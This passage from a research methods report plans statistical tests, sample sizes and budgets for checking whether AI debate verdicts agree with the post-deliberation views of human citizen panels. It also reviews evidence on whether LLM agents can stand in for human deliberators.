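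For example, suppose 70% of judges and 71% of panelists oppose the proposal. With 1,000 people in each group, and treating their answers as independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −2.4 to 4.4 points, which is inside the five-point margin and supports equivalence. With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from about −4.3 to 6.3 points, which extends beyond the margin, so the test is inconclusive. A very large study could find a statistically significant gap that still counts as equivalence, such as two points with an interval from one to three.

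The researchers have to set the margin by judging how large a difference matters. One guide is how much separate panels differ on the same question, since it would be unreasonable to expect debate to match one panel more closely than another panel does. If the researchers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can make it wide enough to accept any gap, such as seven points for a gap of six.

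When a study covers many questions, researchers can test whether the typical gap is small by subtracting the sampling noise from the mean squared gap, taking the square root and checking that the upper confidence limit of the result is below the margin. The average gap is the wrong quantity to test, because a gap of +10 on one question cancels a gap of −10 on another. A few large gaps could remain even when the typical gap is small, so the study should also list the result for each question.

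### One primary score for each claim

The primary score for the claim that debate verdicts match post-deliberation views should be the improvement over baseline, with sampling noise subtracted. Researchers can't get a high score by choosing questions on which opinion never changes, and the score falls when debate moves people away from the panel's view. They should calculate it from the 0-to-10 ratings, then repeat the calculation with the either-or answers to check that the verdicts give a similar result. A confidence interval entirely above zero would show that debate brings people closer to the panel's view than their first opinions were. The equivalence test would then show whether the remaining distance is small enough to ignore.

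To test whether debate moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation, researchers should use the correlation between their shifts across questions as the primary score, with separate baselines and a split survey-only arm. The correlation gives little weight to shifts so small that their direction is mostly chance, and researchers can estimate its noise ceiling. They should also report the average shifts, because the correlation misses any push that affects all the questions equally.

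Neither score can replace the other. If every shift from debate were twice the corresponding shift from deliberation, the true correlation would be 1, but the improvement over baseline would be zero, because judges would overshoot the panel by exactly as much as the baseline fell short of it.

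## Sample size and cost

The correlation between debate shifts and deliberation shifts is calculated across questions, so its precision depends on the number of questions as well as the number of people. It also depends on the number of discussion groups, because the opinions of people who have talked together for a weekend are no longer independent. The costs of adding questions, people and groups differ greatly.

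### People, groups and questions

Recruiting more judges for a study with 12 questions gives more precise estimates of the shifts on those questions, but little information about shifts on other questions. Psychologists face the same problem when they ask a sample of people to respond to a sample of pictures or stories. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and that it must often use more stimuli to reach high power. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

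Using only a few topics can limit a study even when it has many runs. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports 1,980 simulated runs on 12 topics in DelibSim, a benchmark for deliberation among AI agents. Instructing the agents in the norms of good deliberation raised their score for shared understanding by 0.029 (p = 0.005). But in *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of topics, −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. Thousands more runs on the same 12 topics would probably have narrowed that interval very little.

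Power calculations for debate experiments can leave out variation between topics. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that 200 people, 20 in each of ten cells, would be enough to detect a medium-sized interaction between the judging procedure and people's prior beliefs. Because the calculation covers only the sample of people, it supports conclusions about the ten topics they used better than conclusions about scientific claims in general.

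The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike opinions within a discussion group become. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all agree exactly. The design effect shows how much the similarity inflates the sampling variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in a group. With groups of 10 and an ICC of 0.05, it is 1.45, so a panel of 500 provides as much information as about 345 people who never met. In two groups of 250 with the same ICC, those 500 people would provide only as much information as about 37.

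### How many questions

The following example uses assumed values, which a pilot should replace.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true shifts across questions | 0.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale |
| Standard deviation of individual people's changes | 2.5 points |
| True correlation between debate and deliberation shifts | 0.6 |
| Panel | 500 people in 50 groups of 10 |
| ICC within groups | 0.05 |

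The true shifts have a variance of 0.5², or 0.25. The panel's sampling variance is 2.5² × 1.45/500, or about 0.018, which gives a reliability of 0.93. With 60 judges per question, the debate arm's sampling variance is 2.5²/60, or about 0.104, and its reliability is 0.71. The expected observed correlation is therefore 0.6 × √(0.71 × 0.93), or about 0.49.

A standard approximation gives the number of questions needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

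questions = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]²

The function atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, transforms the correlation so that the sampling error is about the same whatever the correlation's value. A correlation of 0.49 requires about 31 questions. With only 10 judges per question, the expected correlation falls to about 0.31, which requires about 80 questions. The table adds the panel's time, assuming about 20 minutes per question, as in America in One Room.

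| Judges per question | Expected correlation | Questions needed | Debate verdicts | Total panel hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 80 | 800 | 13,300 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 51 | 1,020 | 8,500 |
| 60 | 0.49 | 31 | 1,860 | 5,200 |
| 120 | 0.53 | 26 | 3,120 | 4,300 |

Using 10 judges per question requires the fewest verdicts, but each panelist would have to deliberate for almost 27 hours. Using 60 judges per question requires 1,060 more verdicts and saves about 8,200 panel hours. If a verdict takes ten minutes, including the ratings, the extra verdicts take about 177 hours.

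Even with unlimited judges, the study would need about 21 questions. Hewitt and colleagues had about 255 people discussing each topic, already near the point where adding more helps little. Under the assumptions above, doubling their sample would have raised the expected correlation only from about 0.55 to 0.57.

With 200 panelists instead of 500, and 60 judges per question, the study needs only four more questions (35 instead of 31). Each panelist works slightly longer, but the panel's total time falls from 5,200 hours to about 2,300.

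The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the study needs 73 questions instead of 31. The assumed spread of individual changes is probably cautious. The average changes of 0.94 and 1.30 points in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.6 if the changes followed a bell curve. Real changes include many zeros and a few large jumps, so the true standard deviation is likely to be higher. With a standard deviation of 1.6, 24 questions would be enough.

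The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, but errors can be correlated among judges who read the same transcript. If the ICC within a transcript is 0.05 and all 60 judges read the same one, the study needs 60 questions instead of 31. With six transcripts and ten judges for each, it needs 36. Generating five more transcripts costs very little, so using more transcripts is the cheapest improvement available.

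For a claim about one particular question, the number of people matters most. Suppose researchers want to show that verdicts on the chatbot proposal fall within five points of the panel's view. If the true gap is zero, they would need about 1,400 judges and a panel of about 2,050 in groups of ten for 80% power, before any adjustment for baseline views. A panel of 500 is too small for this, however many judges there are.

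### Questions that come in topics

The figure of 31 is right only if every question provides independent evidence. But panels usually discuss several proposals on each topic, and a good argument about solar power may also shift opinion on wind power. The design effect gives a rough correction, where m is the number of questions per topic and the ICC measures how much their evidence about the correlation overlaps.

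Flechtner reports a topic-level ICC of about 0.11 in DelibSim. That figure describes changes in an index of group reasoning among AI agents, so it is only a loose guide to human opinion shifts. With five questions per topic and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the required number of questions from 31 to 44. With an ICC of 0.3, the number rises to 69.

The 65 archived proposals, in 12 topics, are equivalent to about 45 independent questions if the ICC is 0.1, but only about 28 if it is 0.3. Whether the archive is large enough therefore depends partly on the ICC, which researchers could estimate from finished polls before paying any judges.

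Adding questions to an existing topic brings diminishing returns. At an ICC of 0.3, any number of questions about renewable energy would give no more information than three or four independent questions. Spreading the same number of questions over more topics is statistically better, but each new topic needs its own booklet section and experts. With only nine or ten topics, the approximation above is somewhat optimistic, so researchers should check their design by simulating the whole analysis.

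### Three budgets

The budgets below compare a study based on archived polls, a side-by-side study with a small online panel and one with a national in-person panel. Participants' hours follow from the designs, but nearly all the other inputs are assumed prices in 2026 dollars. The closest published guide to pay is Carro and colleagues' experiments, where pay averaged £10.40 to £19.63 an hour. The budgets assume that everyone is paid $20 an hour.

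The archive study has four arms: debate, consultancy, a debate on an unrelated subject and an open conversation with a chatbot. Each arm has 60 responses per question, and each response takes ten minutes. The side-by-side studies each have 300 debate judges and 300 consultancy readers, who read one transcript per topic and spend about three hours each. They also each have 200participants who only receive the briefing (five hours each) and 400 who only answer surveys (one hour each). Deliberators spend about 18 hours each online, over two weekends, or 16 hours in person, including surveys.

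| Item | Archived polls | Online panel of 200 | In-person panel of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 45 in 9 topics | 50 in 10 topics | 45 in 9 topics |
| Participants' time | $36,000 | $136,000 | $224,000 |
| Recruitment and platform fees | $18,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Booklet and experts ($10,000 per topic) | None | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Moderation and venue | None | $25,000 | $200,000 |
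| Travel, hotel and meals ($1,200 each) | None | None | $600,000 |
| Research staff | $60,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$114,000** | **$431,000** | **$1,399,000** |

The organisers' costs are the least certain, and the in-person total could easily be wrong by half. The ranking of the three studies is much more reliable than the totals. The archive study avoids the cost of deliberation, but it needs 45 of the 65 archived proposals to remain usable.

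With a topic-level ICC of 0.1 and the other assumptions from the worked example, all three studies have about 80% power to detect the correlation. The additional million dollars for the in-person panel therefore adds almost no power, but it does make estimates for individual questions more precise. If 71% of panelists oppose the chatbot proposal, the 95% margin of error is about five points with 500 people and eight with 200. A party that makes up a third of the panel would have about 167 members instead of 67, which would help in testing whether debate works equally well for Republicans and Democrats.

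The cost of a question also affects how many judges to use. With a new in-person panel, each extra question takes about 167 hours of panelists' time, or roughly $3,300, while 60 more verdicts cost about $200 in pay. Researchers should therefore collect many verdicts on each question. Archived questions are free, so researchers should use more of them, with fewer judges on each. If all 65 archived proposals were usable, about 24 judges per proposal would give the same 80% power with 1,560 verdicts per arm instead of 2,700.

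### Cheaper ways to deliberate

Moving the deliberation online saves the most money. Without travel, a venue and human moderators, the study with a panel of 500 would cost about $625,000 instead of $1.4 million. Helena's *America in One Room Pennsylvania* describes a series of online America in One Room events since 2019 on a platform developed by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Helena's *A1R Climate and Energy* reports that participants in the climate poll liked the platform, but people can enjoy an online discussion even if it changes their opinions less than meeting in person would. A study that has to match earlier in-person results should randomly assign some groups to each format.

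Researchers can also give each discussion group a random half of the topics. With ten topics of five questions, each member of a 500-person panel would deliberate for about eight hours instead of 15, and 250 people would still discuss each question. The study would keep its 80% power for the correlation. People who don't discuss a topic could serve as an extra comparison group for it, much as in the New Haven experiment. Lower pay would save only about $57,000 after covering the cost of one more topic. The larger benefit is that people are more likely to agree to one day than two, and to finish. However, results for each question would be less precise, especially within parties.

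Stopping early can also save money, but the stopping rule must be fixed in advance. Suppose researchers test the correlation after each of five equal batches of data and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. If debate and deliberation are unrelated, the researchers will still report a correlation about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. One common rule for testing twice sets the threshold for p at about 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end. Under this rule, the online study would stop after five of its ten topics only about one time in five, even if the true correlation were 0.6.

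A stopping rule for judges is more useful. Researchers can recruit judges in batches until the reliability of the debate shifts reaches a target such as 0.7. The decision to stop depends on how noisy the shifts are, not on whether they match the panel's, so it doesn't make a chance match more likely. Researchers should also run a pilot before the panel meets. If the pilot debates produce no reliable differences between questions, there is nothing to correlate with the panel's shifts, and researchers can cancel the panel's weekend.

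### Simulated panels

AI agents could in principle replace the people on the panel. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, suggests training language models on recorded human deliberations so that they can deliberate similarly on new questions. The proposal covers value questions that AI systems already face, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke, and weightier ones they may face later, such as which drugs are safe to approve. Leike offered it for discussion and noted that he was not a social scientist.

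Recorded deliberations are a sensible source of training data because they show how people respond to objections as well as what they conclude. But a model can learn to produce convincing transcripts without learning how a panel's opinions would change. DelibSim tests whether existing models, which have not been trained this way, can do both. Five agents answer the survey from a real citizens' assembly, discuss a topic from that assembly for two rounds, and then answer the survey again.

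The discussions scored 2.94 for quality on a scale from 0 to 4, close to the 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. The agents did much worse on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how closely people's agreement about the relevant considerations matches their agreement about policy. Flechtner reports a gain of 0.029 with the most detailed instructions, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The effect was largest on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and was negative on topics such as begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden, which is a problem for a study of values.

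The agents' opinions were also only about a third as diverse as people's at the start (the average distance between two participants' survey answers was 6.5 for agents and 18.8 for people). During discussion, this distance fell by 1.21 among people and rose by 0.26 to 0.37 among agents. Flechtner treats the difference in direction as a sign that the agents don't deliberate as people do, but this inference is doubtful because opinion in the Meta forums also converged among people who only answered surveys. The agents' lower diversity at the start is stronger evidence.

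Giving the agents different personalities doesn't solve the problem. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner built personas from the survey answers of real assembly members. Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* offers a more direct comparison by simulating South Korea's poll on two nuclear reactors. Among human panelists who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the information stage and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across six models. By the end, most agents on every model favored halting construction, and support for resuming it was 10 to 29 points below the panel's.

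Discussion didn't seem to drive these results, since agents reasoning alone ended within nine points of them. When agents saw an argument against their current position, 81–93% switched sides if it was labeled as coming from their own previous turn. In every model, fewer switched when the label named another participant than when there was no label. Although the simulated discussion lacked the real one's expert sessions and moderators, and this is a single poll, agents that discount other participants' arguments are an odd model of deliberation.

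A larger simulation wouldn't correct such errors. With thousands of agents, sampling noise would almost disappear and reliability would approach 1, but a model's 15-point error would remain. Agreement with debate verdicts would be especially hard to interpret if the debaters and simulated panelists came from the same model family, since both might favour the same side for the same reason.

A simulated panel therefore needs its own check against people, and that check has the same sample-size problem as the debate study. To test whether simulated shifts track human ones across questions, researchers need dozens of questions on which people have deliberated. If a model is trained on recorded deliberations, as Leike proposes, those questions must come from topics outside the training data. The model may also know the results of published polls. In the Korean case, all six models could name the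 real outcome when asked directly, although disguising the plant's name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel. Researchers would need to repeat at least part of the check for each new model version.

Researchers can combine human and simulated panels by simulating deliberation on every question and having people deliberate on a random subset. The human results then correct the average error of the simulated ones. How much this reduces the number of human deliberations needed depends on how closely the gap between debate and the simulated panel tracks the gap between debate and a human panel from question to question. If the two gaps correlate at 0.5, 30 questions with human deliberation and any number of simulated ones can estimate the average gap between debate and human panels only as precisely as about 40 questions with human deliberation alone. At a correlation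 of 0.9, the limit rises to about 158. The gain at 0.5 would hardly justify the extra work, and only a study with people can show which correlation is closer to the truth.

Organisers could also run simulated discussions while drafting the booklet to look for arguments they had missed, such as the risk that a company will shut down a companion app overnight. This more modest use doesn't require the simulations to predict opinion. The agents in the Korean study nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. The study could not test whether the agents' arguments reflect what real people would say, so the advisory committee would still have to decide which ones belong in the booklet.
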